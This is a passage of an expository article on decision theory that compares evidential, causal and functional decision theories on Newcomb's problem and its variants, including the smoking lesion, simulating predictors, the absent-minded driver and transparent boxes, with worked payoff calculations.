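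An agent who knows her group is in the same position, since her group gives her all the evidence that her act could give. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence can produce a version of EDT that smokes and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gallow, reviewing an essay collection in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, links the defence to José Luis Bermúdez's claim that realistic cases never set EDT against CDT, because a realistic agent can gather the available information about the prediction before she acts. But an agent cannot always gather this information. If the predictor uses a gene variant or a brain measurement that she has never seen, she may have no tickle to notice.

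Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who favours one-boxing, thinks instead that an agent who can feel the tickle is not in a real smoking-lesion case, so the case cannot be used against EDT. Neal therefore constructs a case without a tickle. Everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and the lesion works by making people more likely to adopt a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke. EDT then seems to recommend abstaining, which Neal still thinks is wrong.

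Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking would also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice for those people, so the lesion must work through something other than their decision rule. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone knows about the correlation. Eells has a different objection to the lesion, which is that no lesion could affect which rule a rational agent uses. But that would require everyone to have already settled on the correct decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem is good evidence that they have not.

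Neal then extends the verdict on smoking to the category predictor. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, but the agent does not know whether it relies on these differences or on something else, such as bowling scores. If she knew every causal link between her background and the prediction, she would take both boxes. This is true whatever the links are, so she should take both boxes even without knowing them. Neal suspects that one-boxers overlook this because there are too many possible links to picture.

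John Pollock gives a simpler version of the argument, in which the predictor reads a gene and the agent can take a test for it. He argues that she should take both boxes whichever variant the test shows, so she should also take both without the test. Ahmed answers that she faces different problems before and after testing, because her act is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. Different choices can therefore be rational. He says that anyone who insists the choices must match is assuming that EDT is wrong.

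Neal thinks that in his version of the smoking lesion, EDT would recommend paying to learn whether one has the lesion and then smoking either way, which he finds clearly irrational. Whether an evidential theorist would pay depends on what paying is evidence of. Suppose that, in the example with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictor fills the box only for the first group, and the agent can learn her group for $500. If buying the test is no evidence about her group, she expects to find a full box half of the time and to take both boxes, which is worth $500,500 after the fee. Taking one box untested is worth $800,000, so she would refuse the test even if it were free. But if buying the test is as strong a sign that she is in the first group as one-boxing is, buying it is worth $800,500, and she pays. Neal's criticism therefore holds only on the second assumption, although refusing free information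 is no easier to defend. Ahmed's reply explains why EDT can behave this way but does not make the behaviour attractive.

### Functional decision theory and mere correlation

FDT recommends two-boxing if the predictor knows only facts about the agent that do not depend on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent treats the correlation between smoking and cancer as "merely statistical" and imagines the same risk of cancer whether or not she smokes. Similarly, an FDT agent who does not know her group and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty expects $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing.

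MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve modelling their reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from, or perhaps it has painted the transparent box her favourite colour. Because such predictors don't model her reasoning, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that is supposed to motivate it. An FDT theorist could accept this verdict, as Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because people who favour one box do not usually care how the predictor works.

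A defender of FDT can answer that they should care. An English agent can't make herself Scottish by one-boxing, but her group's statistics may depend on her decision procedure, because other members may share it. Suppose a tenth of the people the predictor observed in her group reason exactly as she does. If she imagines her procedure returning "one box", she must imagine them one-boxing too. This might raise the group's share of one-boxers from 20% to 30%, which would not change a forecast of the majority choice, or from 45% to 55%, which would. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to that share, an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points outweighs the loss of K.

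MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes at an arbitrary point. Suppose a lesion makes people one-box and also, by some physical route, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Suppose instead that the route runs through an agent who looks at the lesion, sees that it will cause one-boxing and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT would then recommend one-boxing, because somebody is making a prediction. But there could also be agents who understand only partly what they are doing, or barely at all. FDT's advice must change at some degree of sophistication, and he finds it implausible that such a small physical difference could matter so much.

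One reply is that if the added agent only reads the lesion, her forecast still depends on the lesion and not on the chooser's decision procedure, so FDT still recommends two-boxing. This answers MacAskill's first example but not his second, in which the lesion gradually becomes more complicated until it works like a predictor.

Another reply is that any theory which picks the best option will sometimes change its advice after a tiny change in the facts. EDT does so when R passes 0.5005, but the two acts have the same expected value at that point, so the change matters little. This defence works for FDT only if dependence on a decision procedure comes in degrees. If it does, the advantage of one-boxing can rise smoothly from −$1,000 through zero. If it is all or nothing, then with an 80% accurate predictor the advantage jumps from −$1,000 to $599,000, and the objection still applies. Yudkowsky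 and Soares say that the dependence can weaken, but without a formal definition nobody can calculate by how much.

MacAskill doubts that anyone can define when two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different algorithms if it means the same. He concludes that no physical fact settles which algorithm a process is running, and that FDT's advice is therefore indeterminate even when the predictor simulates the agent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concedes that FDT's definitions may have problems but argues that well-defined variants can achieve what FDT attempted.

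## A predictor that runs simulations of the agent

MacAskill's calculator example is a problem for FDT even when the predictor simulates the agent. But a simulation may give a CDT agent a causal reason to take one box. If the simulated person has the same thoughts and feelings as the real one, an agent who is deciding cannot tell which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box.

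Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, made this argument after asking how the predictor could be so accurate. He had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson thought of it independently and put it on his blog in November 2005. Neal's 2026 paper gives the most detailed version, in which the predictor measures the agent's brain and body, quickly simulates her deliberating in a copy of the room, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. All the payoffs below go to the real agent.

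| | Agent is real, simulation took one box | Agent is real, simulation took both | Agent is the simulation, real agent will take one box | Agent is the simulation, real agent will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

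Taking both boxes is no longer better in every column. A causal theorist therefore has to weigh the columns by their probabilities, and if she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she values one-boxing at

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this sum, because the gain in each column depends only on who she is.

EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of R × (M − K), or $999,000 × R. With a nearly perfect simulation, this is about twice the CDT figure, because the evidential theorist treats her choice as a sign of what her counterpart does, while the causal theorist counts only the effects of her own choice. Neal adds that two people face the choice, so if both take one box, the causal gains sum to 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. An FDT agent arrives at the full $999,000 difference directly, without needing to know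 which of the two she is, because she compares $1,000,000 from one output of her decision function with $1,000 from the other.

### Does accurate prediction require a simulation?

The agent usually knows the predictor's track record but not its method, which Aaronson tries to infer from that record. He argues that an agent could base her choice on any memory or passing thought, so a predictor that can reliably foresee the choice should be able to foresee anything else about her. He calls such a prediction "you-complete", and he counts anything that can predict a person's future behaviour as another instance of that person.

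One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the agent will take, and might need to model only a small part of her brain. Aaronson then made the more modest claim that the predictor must foresee anything that might affect the choice, and that the agent should doubt whether she is the real agent or the simulation whenever she is thinking about something relevant to the boxes.

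Very little information about some people may be relevant to predicting their choice. The same reader imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous, so the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. The predictor could be highly accurate about such people without simulating anyone, and they would have no causal reason to take one box.

Neal claims only that near-perfect accuracy, such as 0.9999, needs a simulation. Some people's choices may depend on whether they recall a certain memory or their pencil breaks, and a predictor with coarser data will miss these cases. He concedes that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, though he thinks a close one is probably possible in principle. If he is right, the intuition that one should take one box when R is close to 1 does not favour EDT over CDT, since both recommend it. But his claim depends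 on who is playing, as the example of the famous solution shows. If the players have firm and well-known opinions, a predictor could be very accurate by much simpler means.

### Consciousness, concern and even odds

Suppose that the predictor does run a simulation. The argument still assumes that the simulation is conscious, that the simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings, and that she is as likely to be one as the other. None of these has to hold fully. Let w be her probability of being the simulation. CDT favours one box if w × M exceeds (1 − w) × K, or when

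w > K/(M + K) = 1/1001.

Neal bases the claim about consciousness on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Someone who thinks that a simulation would have no experiences can be sure that she is not one. Neal would then treat the simulation like a forecast from group statistics, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Someone less certain might give functionalism a probability of 1% and, if it is true, accept even odds that she is the simulation. Then w is 0.005, and under CDT the expected value of one-boxing is still $4,005 higher than that of two-boxing. FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness, because a model with no experiences can still compute the agent's decision function.

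The simulated agent gains nothing for herself, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what she would find in the box, and another suggested stopping the simulation before she could look. In the comments on his earlier post, Aaronson says that her goal, by assumption, is to maximise what the person in the real world earns. If she doesn't care about that person, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT then tells her to take both boxes.

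Neal finds such indifference bizarre and possibly incoherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so anyone who does not care about someone almost identical to her has no reason to care about her own future. An egoist could answer that her future self will inherit her body and memories, whereas the real agent will inherit nothing from the simulation. This position seems consistent, and the argument for one-boxing fails for anyone who holds it. But at even odds, the argument requires only that the simulated agent value a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

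Even odds are natural when there is exactly one simulation and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes it from reality. But if the agent is a computer program, a predictor could copy it exactly, and Neal notes that two identical runs might amount to a single conscious being. The agent would then be both in the simulation and in reality, and her choice would have both effects, which would raise the causal gain from one-boxing to $999,000.

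The odds become controversial if the number of simulations is uncertain. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is the case in the earlier example, where the box is full with probability 1/4 + p/2. The predictor there simulates the agent only if a fair coin lands tails, so one agent faces the boxes on heads and two on tails. The same question arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin and cannot remember any earlier waking.

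- Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2, so the agent is the simulation with probability 1/4.
- Thirders weight each possibility by the number of agents in it. Tails then has probability 2/3, and the agent is the simulation with probability 1/3.

The choice of rule can change CDT's advice. Suppose the opaque box can hold only $2,500. A firm one-boxer averages 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and a firm two-boxer averages 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. A causal theorist who is a halfer values one-boxing, relative to two-boxing, at ¼ × $2,500 − ¾ × $1,000 = −$125, so she takes both boxes and does worse on average. A thirder values it at ⅓ × $2,500 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $167, so she takes only the opaque box. Multiplying the thirder's value by 1.5, the average number of agents who face the choice, gives $250, which is the difference between the two averages.

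An evidential theorist gets the right answer by using the halfer's probabilities. If she expects the simulation to do whatever she does, one-boxing gains $1,500 on tails and loses $1,000 on heads, so with equal probabilities the expected gain is $250. The thirder's probabilities, 2/3 for tails and 1/3 for heads, give $667. That figure is too high because it counts tails twice, when her reasoning already accounts for both agents.

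### Three simulations and a majority vote

If the predictor cannot simulate the agent perfectly, it might run several simulations and predict the majority choice. Neal works through the case of three simulations. For simplicity, he assumes that choices vary only because the agent deliberately randomises, so the real agent and each simulated one independently take one box with the same probability p.

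Two of the three simulations can take one box in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three do so with probability p³. The chance that the box is full is therefore

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

and the real agent expects to win

u = q × M + (1 − p) × K.

The best p lies where the slope of u is zero:

du/dp = 6p(1 − p) × M − K = 0, so p(1 − p) = 1/6000.

This equation has two solutions, and the larger one, p = 0.99983, gives the maximum. At that value, the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games and expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than an agent that always takes one box.

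With one simulation, the agent doesn't profit from lowering p, because the matching rule applies and any drop in p loses about a thousand times what it earns. With three simulations, the prediction follows the majority. If the agent lowers p from 1 by a small amount e, the opaque box is empty only when at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e². At e = 1/6000, the agent gains 17 cents from K and loses 8 cents from M on average.

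The gain grows with the number of simulations, because a majority vote among more simulations is less sensitive to a few two-boxers. For an odd number n, the slope of q is n times the chance that the other n − 1 simulations split evenly. Setting this slope equal to K/M gives the following results.

| Simulations | Best p | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
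| 5 | 0.994 | $1,000,004 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $1,000,045 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 |
| No limit | approaches 0.5 | approaches $1,000,500 |

With very many simulations, the majority almost certainly chooses the likelier act, so the predictor in effect follows the threshold rule, which it could apply without simulations by reading p directly.

### The same vote as CDT sees it

An agent who deliberates in the three-simulation case does not set p for everyone. There are four people she might be, and she is real with probability 1/4. If she is a simulation, her vote matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Neal therefore puts the gain from taking one box at

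−¼ × K + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × M.

This gain is exactly a quarter of du/dp, so it is zero at the best p. The agent is then indifferent between the acts and has no reason to overrule her coin. Under the threshold rule, by contrast, she should take both boxes once the coin has landed, according to both CDT and EDT. Neal also shows that the best p is stable against small changes. If she considers a slightly higher p, the gain turns negative and she wants to lower p. The reverse holds for a slightly lower p.

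At p = 1 the formula gives −$250. If the agent is sure that all the others take one box, her own vote cannot change the majority, and she has a one-in-four chance of being real and able to pick up K. Firm one-boxing is therefore not ratifiable for a causal theorist here, although it earns only eight cents less than the best policy.

At p = 0 the gain is also −$250. If the agent is sure that the others take both boxes, one vote for one-boxing will be outvoted, so she takes both boxes too. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and it pays only $1,000. This could not happen with a single simulation, because its vote always decides.

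She ends up at the bad policy only if she is very sure what the others will do. Taking one box is worth less than taking both only when p is above 0.99983 or below about 1/6000. At p = 1/2, it is worth $374,750 more. A causal theorist who begins undecided and keeps adjusting p in the better direction will reach the good policy, but one who has always been a convinced two-boxer may never leave the bad one. More simulations make the bad policy harder to escape. With 101 of them, an agent who begins with any p below 0.297 will move towards two-boxing, even though she is now almost certain to be a simulation.

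An agent using EDT or FDT does not get stuck at two-boxing if it evaluates p itself. An evidential theorist who considers a new value of p expects the other three to use it too, as Neal assumes. An FDT agent imagines the same change in all four because they run the same decision function. Both compare $1,000 at p = 0 with $1,000,000.08 at the best p. But if an evidential theorist is already certain of p and considers only the act, Neal's formula gives her the same −$250 at p = 0 that it gives a causal theorist.

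### The absent-minded driver

Economists had met the same difficulty in a problem without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver on a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has passed one. His policy therefore applies at both intersections, just as the agent's policy applies to both her and her simulation.

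If he exits with probability x, he gets home with probability (1 − x)x and reaches the motel with probability (1 − x)². His expected payoff is 4(1 − x)x + (1 − x)², which has a maximum of 4/3 at x = 1/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* reaches this answer by optimising the shared probability directly, as an FDT agent would.

At an intersection, the driver may want to change this plan. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein give the first a probability of 3/5. If he chooses a new x to use from here on, 1/3 no longer looks best. The only x that he would not want to revise is 5/9, which has an expected payoff of only 1.19 when he plans the trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call the case a paradox because he wants to change his plan even though nothing has happened except what he knew would happen.

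They show that the conflict disappears if the driver decides only what to do at this intersection and assumes that he will follow the old plan at the other. Exiting then gives

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues from the first intersection, the old plan takes him home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

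3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The driver is indifferent and can keep to the plan. His calculation has the same form as Neal's, in which the agent varies her own act and holds the others' policy fixed. A driver who instead revises x for the whole journey counts the effect of his choice at the second intersection twice, once because he may be there now and again because he may arrive there later.

The thirder's probabilities are needed here too. A halfer would give the first intersection a probability of 2/3 at x = 1/3, value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, and so abandon the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also show how to take money from a halfer. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone faces a choice once or twice, with no memory of the first time. At each choice she can accept a bet that wins $1.10 if she faces only one choice and loses $1 if she faces two. A halfer always accepts,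 so she wins $1.10 half of the time and loses $2 the other half.

Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless have no firm view about which beliefs are right, or whether the driver should treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that the driver considers different things when he plans than when he acts, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency.

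### Stable policies that are not the best

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, as in the driver's case, whenever a decision-maker may face the same choice several times without knowing it, the best policy is stable for someone who uses the thirder's probabilities and varies only the present act. Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* states the result in terms of decision theories. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a close relative of FDT that picks in advance the policy with the highest expected utility. SIA, the self-indication assumption, corresponds to the thirder's rule. In Taylor's settings, an agent sees only her current situation and remembers no earlier ones.

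The proof compares the best policy with one that makes some act slightly more likely. To a first approximation, the change in the agent's expected utility is the sum of what that act gains in each place where she might be choosing, weighted by how often she expects to be there. The thirder's probabilities use the same weights. So if CDT preferred the act, shifting towards it would improve the policy, which is impossible because the policy is already the best.

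Taylor also shows that the converse fails, because a policy that no small shift can improve may still be much worse than another. In the three-simulation case, three values of p are ratifiable for CDT: 0, about 1/6000 and 0.99983. The middle one is the worst policy available, worth eight cents less than two-boxing. It is ratifiable only because the slope of u is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The driver can also keep to a worse policy without randomising. Suppose his payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road. If he is sure that he always exits, he must be at the first intersection, and continuing would only lead him to exit at the second. He therefore exits and gets 1, but never exiting would have given him 2.

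A causal theorist who accepts all of this still needs a way to choose among the stable policies. She could pick the one that was best in advance, but then she would be choosing by comparing whole policies, as FDT does.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors that run no simulations, provided that the prediction changes smoothly with the agent's policy. The agent then assigns probabilities as if simulations were producing the prediction. But they prove that in some problems where the prediction jumps, no reasonable view about who one might be will always lead CDT to accept the best policy. The threshold rule has such a jump at p = 1/2. At any other p, a small change in p doesn't affect what is in the box, so a causal theorist has no reason to give up K on the grounds that she might be inside the predictor.

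## Transparent boxes: when the agent sees the prediction

In every case so far, the agent has had at most indirect evidence of the prediction, and Neal requires that she not know it in the standard problem. The transparent Newcomb problem removes this condition by making both boxes transparent. Before she chooses, the agent can see whether the box that may hold M is full or empty, and therefore what the predictor expected.

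When the agent can see the prediction, her act can depend on it. A deterministic policy specifies what she does if the box is full and what she does if it is empty, so there are four possible policies. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the agents who follow them one-boxers, two-boxers, conformists and rebels.

| Agent | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Predictions that would come true |
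|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | Takes one box: $1,000,000 | Takes one box: $0 | One-boxing |
| Two-boxer | Takes both: $1,001,000 | Takes both: $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Conformist | Takes one box: $1,000,000 | Takes both: $1,000 | Either |
| Rebel | Takes both: $1,001,000 | Takes one box: $0 | Neither |

For one-boxers and two-boxers, exactly one definite prediction is self-consistent. For a conformist, both predictions are self-consistent, so the predictor will be right whichever it makes, and its accuracy does not determine whether she leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. For a rebel, neither prediction is self-consistent. An announced probability might still be accurate for her, but the box has to be either full or empty, so even a predictor that knows her policy perfectly cannot follow the rule "fill the box if and only if she will one-box".

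### Three ways to repair the problem

One repair, used by Meacham (2010) in *Binding and Its Consequences*, is to exclude rebels by admitting only agents whose dispositions make a correct prediction possible. He also assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty for conformists. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends rebelling, so excluding rebels does not affect his comparison of the two theories, but a theory that did recommend it could not be tested on this problem. Since conformists get only K from a stingy predictor, an agent can win M only if she is disposed to take just the one box even when she sees that it is empty, which would leave her with nothing. She never has to do this if the predictor is infallible, but she sometimes will if it makes mistakes.

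Gary Drescher's 2006 version admits every agent, and the predictor only has to predict what she would do if she saw a full box. It fills the box if it predicts that she would one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the same rule. A rebel would take both boxes on seeing a full one, so the predictor leaves it empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the prediction about what she would do with a full box was still correct.

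The drawback is that an empty box no longer indicates what the agent is about to do. Nobody can check the prediction behind an empty box either, because the agent never sees a full one. Comparing boxes with acts is therefore a misleading way to score the predictor. A conformist always seems to confirm the prediction, even when the predictor has misread her, and a rebel always seems to refute it.

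Drescher's question is one of several that a predictor could ask. The forum post compares predictors that test an agent's response to a full box, to an empty box, or to both. A predictor that tests both needs a default for agents whose two responses differ. In the last column of the table below, that default is an empty box.

| Agent | Tests the response to a full box | Tests the response to an empty box | Tests both, and fills the box only for one-boxing in both |
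|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

If the predictor tests only the response to an empty box, rebelling is the most profitable policy. The agent therefore needs to know which response the predictor tests.

A third repair follows MacDermott and colleagues' principle that predictions should depend on the agent's policy, meaning her decision rule. They argue for it with a graph in which an arrow runs from one variable to another whose probabilities depend on it. Because the agent sees the prediction, an arrow runs from the prediction to her decision. If the prediction also depends on the decision, a second arrow runs back and creates a cycle. The standard method of calculating probabilities from such a graph starts with the variables that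 depend on nothing else and works forward, so it fails when each of two variables has to come before the other. If the prediction depends on the policy instead, and the decision depends on both the policy and the prediction, there is no cycle.

The difficulty arises even without a causal loop. Suppose somebody makes only the statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box and 99% of two-boxers find an empty one. In a population of rebels, this claim is false whatever the predictor does, because rebels take one box only when it is empty.

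Making the prediction depend on the agent's policy guarantees a consistent problem but doesn't fully specify it. All three predictors in the table follow this principle, yet they reward different policies. The problem statement must also specify how the predictor treats each policy, including the policy's responses to a box the agent may never see.

### The verdicts at 99% accuracy

Suppose that the predictor uses Drescher's rule and has a 99% chance of being right about how the agent would respond to a full box. If she sees a full box, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If she sees an empty one, they pay nothing and $1,000. Her act gives her no evidence about contents that she can already see, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes in either case. The predictor usually foresees this, and her average winnings are

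0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

MacDermott and colleagues give the same total, but their footnote has $1,000,000 where it should have $1,001,000. Using $1,000,000 would give $10,990.

A conformist finds a full box 99 times in 100 and otherwise takes both boxes, so she averages

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

A one-boxer averages $10 less, because she also leaves K behind when the predictor has misread her. A rebel averages $10,010.

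FDT recommends the conformist's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares let q be the agent's probability of taking both boxes on seeing an empty one. One-boxing on seeing a full box is worth $990,000 + $10q and two-boxing is worth $10,010 + $990q, so one-boxing is ahead by at least $979,010. On seeing an empty box she should take both, which makes q equal to 1 and adds the full $10.

The predictor does not need to be nearly this good. If its accuracy is R, the conformist's policy beats two-boxing when

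R × M + (1 − R) × K > (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K,

which simplifies to R > M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025.

An FDT agent reaches this verdict by asking what her decision function should return when its input is a full box, rather than treating the full box as a fixed fact. If the function returned "two boxes", she reasons, she would probably have seen an empty box instead. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness and show that it is enough to produce the verdict. Versions of EDT and CDT that evaluate whole policies without updating also take one box on seeing a full one, whereas a version of FDT that updates takes both. As in the original problem, the lack of a formal definition of subjunctive dependence therefore matters little.

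### Is it rational to leave a visible $1,000 behind?

In the original problem, a two-boxer has to argue that the likely contents of the box should not vary with the act. When the boxes are transparent, she can see the full box and the $1,000, and nobody will take the million away if she picks up both. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing in the original problem without the usual appeal to causal dominance, which they think is a false principle. They rely instead on a link between rational choice, guidance and the option that is actually best, which the agent can identify when the boxes are transparent.

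Two-boxers also used the transparent case to explain why they are not rich, an argument Meacham credits to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing here, and their followers usually leave with $1,000, while people who always take one box usually leave with $1,000,000. An evidential theorist who cites her wealth in the original problem must explain why her poverty in this one does not count against her. If she answers that the predictor rewards irrational people, a causal theorist can say the same about the original problem. The argument works against EDT but does not support two-boxing, since an agent who takes one box in both problems has no such inconsistency to explain.

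Yudkowsky and Soares defend that agent by comparing her with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds the hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He cannot make her pay once they arrive. An agent who follows EDT or CDT would then keep the money, so a perceptive driver leaves her in the desert. Many people think she should pay, although the rescue corresponds to M and the $1,000 to K. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing affects these people's intuitions, including through the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer. A two-boxer could agree and reply that without the debt of gratitude she has no reason to pay. But the story makes Drescher's rule look less contrived, because the driver has to predict only what she would do in the city. If he leaves her in the desert, she never has to decide whether to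 pay.

The main argument for leaving the $1,000 is based on precommitment. Before the predictor examines her, a follower of either EDT or CDT would gladly bind herself to one-box on seeing a full box. In the method described in the forum post, she deposits $1,001 and gets it back only if she one-boxes, so taking the extra $1,000 would cost her $1,001. If the deposit applies only when the box is full, it raises her average winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. An agent who can do this doesn't need to plan ahead or have the money for a deposit.

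The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this step. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would bind herself to one-boxing if she knew about the problem before the prediction. She would then take only one box, but she would be carrying out her plan rather than making a new decision. The benefit of the plan therefore does not show that an unbound agent could rationally choose to one-box.

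Meacham considers a related defence of the standard theories, that the bad result is due to the agent's inability to bind herself. He objects that a problem in which she can bind herself is a different problem, and that doing well in it does not excuse a theory under which she does badly in this one, especially when another theory avoids this. He constructs such a theory, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should follow the strategy with the highest expected utility by her initial credences. The strategy specifies an act for each situation, so she still uses what she sees to choose her act, but not to rank strategies.

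The obvious objection is that she should do what looks reasonable given what she believes now. Meacham replies that this assumes the standard theory is right about what is reasonable. His reply shows that the objection is not decisive, but for the same reason he cannot refute someone who finds it obvious that she should choose based on her current beliefs.

Meacham also has to specify how far back "initial" goes. Suppose the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. A causal theorist who can bind herself will no longer commit to one-boxing, since nothing she does can affect the forecast, but an evidential theorist will still commit if she has not yet seen the boxes. If her first credences already reflect knowledge of what is in the box, the evidential theorist will not commit either. Meacham finds it arbitrary to rely on an agent's actual first credences, and prefers the credences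 she ought to have with no evidence. On that reading, the evidential version of his theory can require even someone born knowing that the box is full to leave the $1,000.

Average winnings settle the matter only once we decide what to compare. Sjölander proposes measuring a theory by what would happen if an intervention, such as education, made everyone in a population follow it. If the intervention comes before the predictor examines people, the conformist's policy earns $979,010 more per person. If it comes after the boxes are filled, making people take both earns $1,000 more for each person who would otherwise have left K behind. Two-boxers and their critics agree on both figures but disagree about which intervention resembles a choice.

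Another argument against EDT, which does not depend on binding, is that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knows that she will choose without looking, she faces the original problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. Looking reduces her average to $11,000, so the blindfold is worth $979,000 to her, even though the information she avoids is free and true. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning more. A causal theorist would not pay for the blindfold, because she takes both boxes with or without it.

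### Seeing a prediction that one is certain to falsify

Suppose an agent is certain she will take both boxes, and she sees a full one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, there is no paradox, because it is wrong about one two-boxer in 100 and she should conclude that it was wrong about her. A conformist who finds an empty box should likewise conclude that the predictor was wrong. Under Drescher's rule, she loses nothing by taking both boxes, because the prediction did not depend on what she would do with an empty one.

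Few people can be that certain of what they will do, however, and the full box is evidence about it. Let t be the agent's probability, before she looks, that she would take both boxes on seeing a full one. After she sees it, this probability should fall to

0.01t / (0.01t + 0.99(1 − t)).

The agent has learned that someone who examined her closely expected her to leave the $1,000. If she was 99% sure she would two-box, she should now be only 50% sure. If she was 90% sure, she should now be about 8% sure.

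The prediction the agent sees is evidence about what she will do, but it does not give her a reason to do it. Someone who takes one box only because that was predicted, and would have taken both if that had been predicted, is conforming to the prediction, and her choice does not support either act. A causal decision theorist who has become unsure what she will do still values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, and an FDT agent still prefers the policy that made a full box likely.

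With a supposedly infallible predictor, the agent is certain that the predictor is never wrong, that she will take both boxes and that the box is full. These cannot all be true, so she has to give up one of them. She may have misjudged her own resolve, the predictor may be fallible, or she may be inside a simulation run to find out what she would do. If she really is sure to take both boxes, the first explanation is ruled out, and the predictor's infallibility is the natural thing to doubt.

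The assumption of infallibility also changes EDT's advice. An agent who sees a full box and is certain that the predictor is infallible assigns two-boxing a probability of zero. The conditional expectation of two-boxing is then undefined, and Yudkowsky and Soares' formulation of EDT excludes acts with zero probability. One-boxing is the only act left, so she takes one box, and the predictor can correctly fill it for her. If she allows any chance of error, however small, EDT can compare the two acts again and recommends taking both boxes. A causal theorist can ask what would happen if she took both boxes even when she is sure that she won't. She would gain $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both, and an infallible predictor therefore never shows her a full box.

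## An announced probability that must come true

A transparent box can show the agent only a definite prediction, and a rebel will falsify whichever one she sees. A predictor that announces a probability f might still be right about her, if it can find a self-consistent value, where r(f) = f.

### Continuous responses

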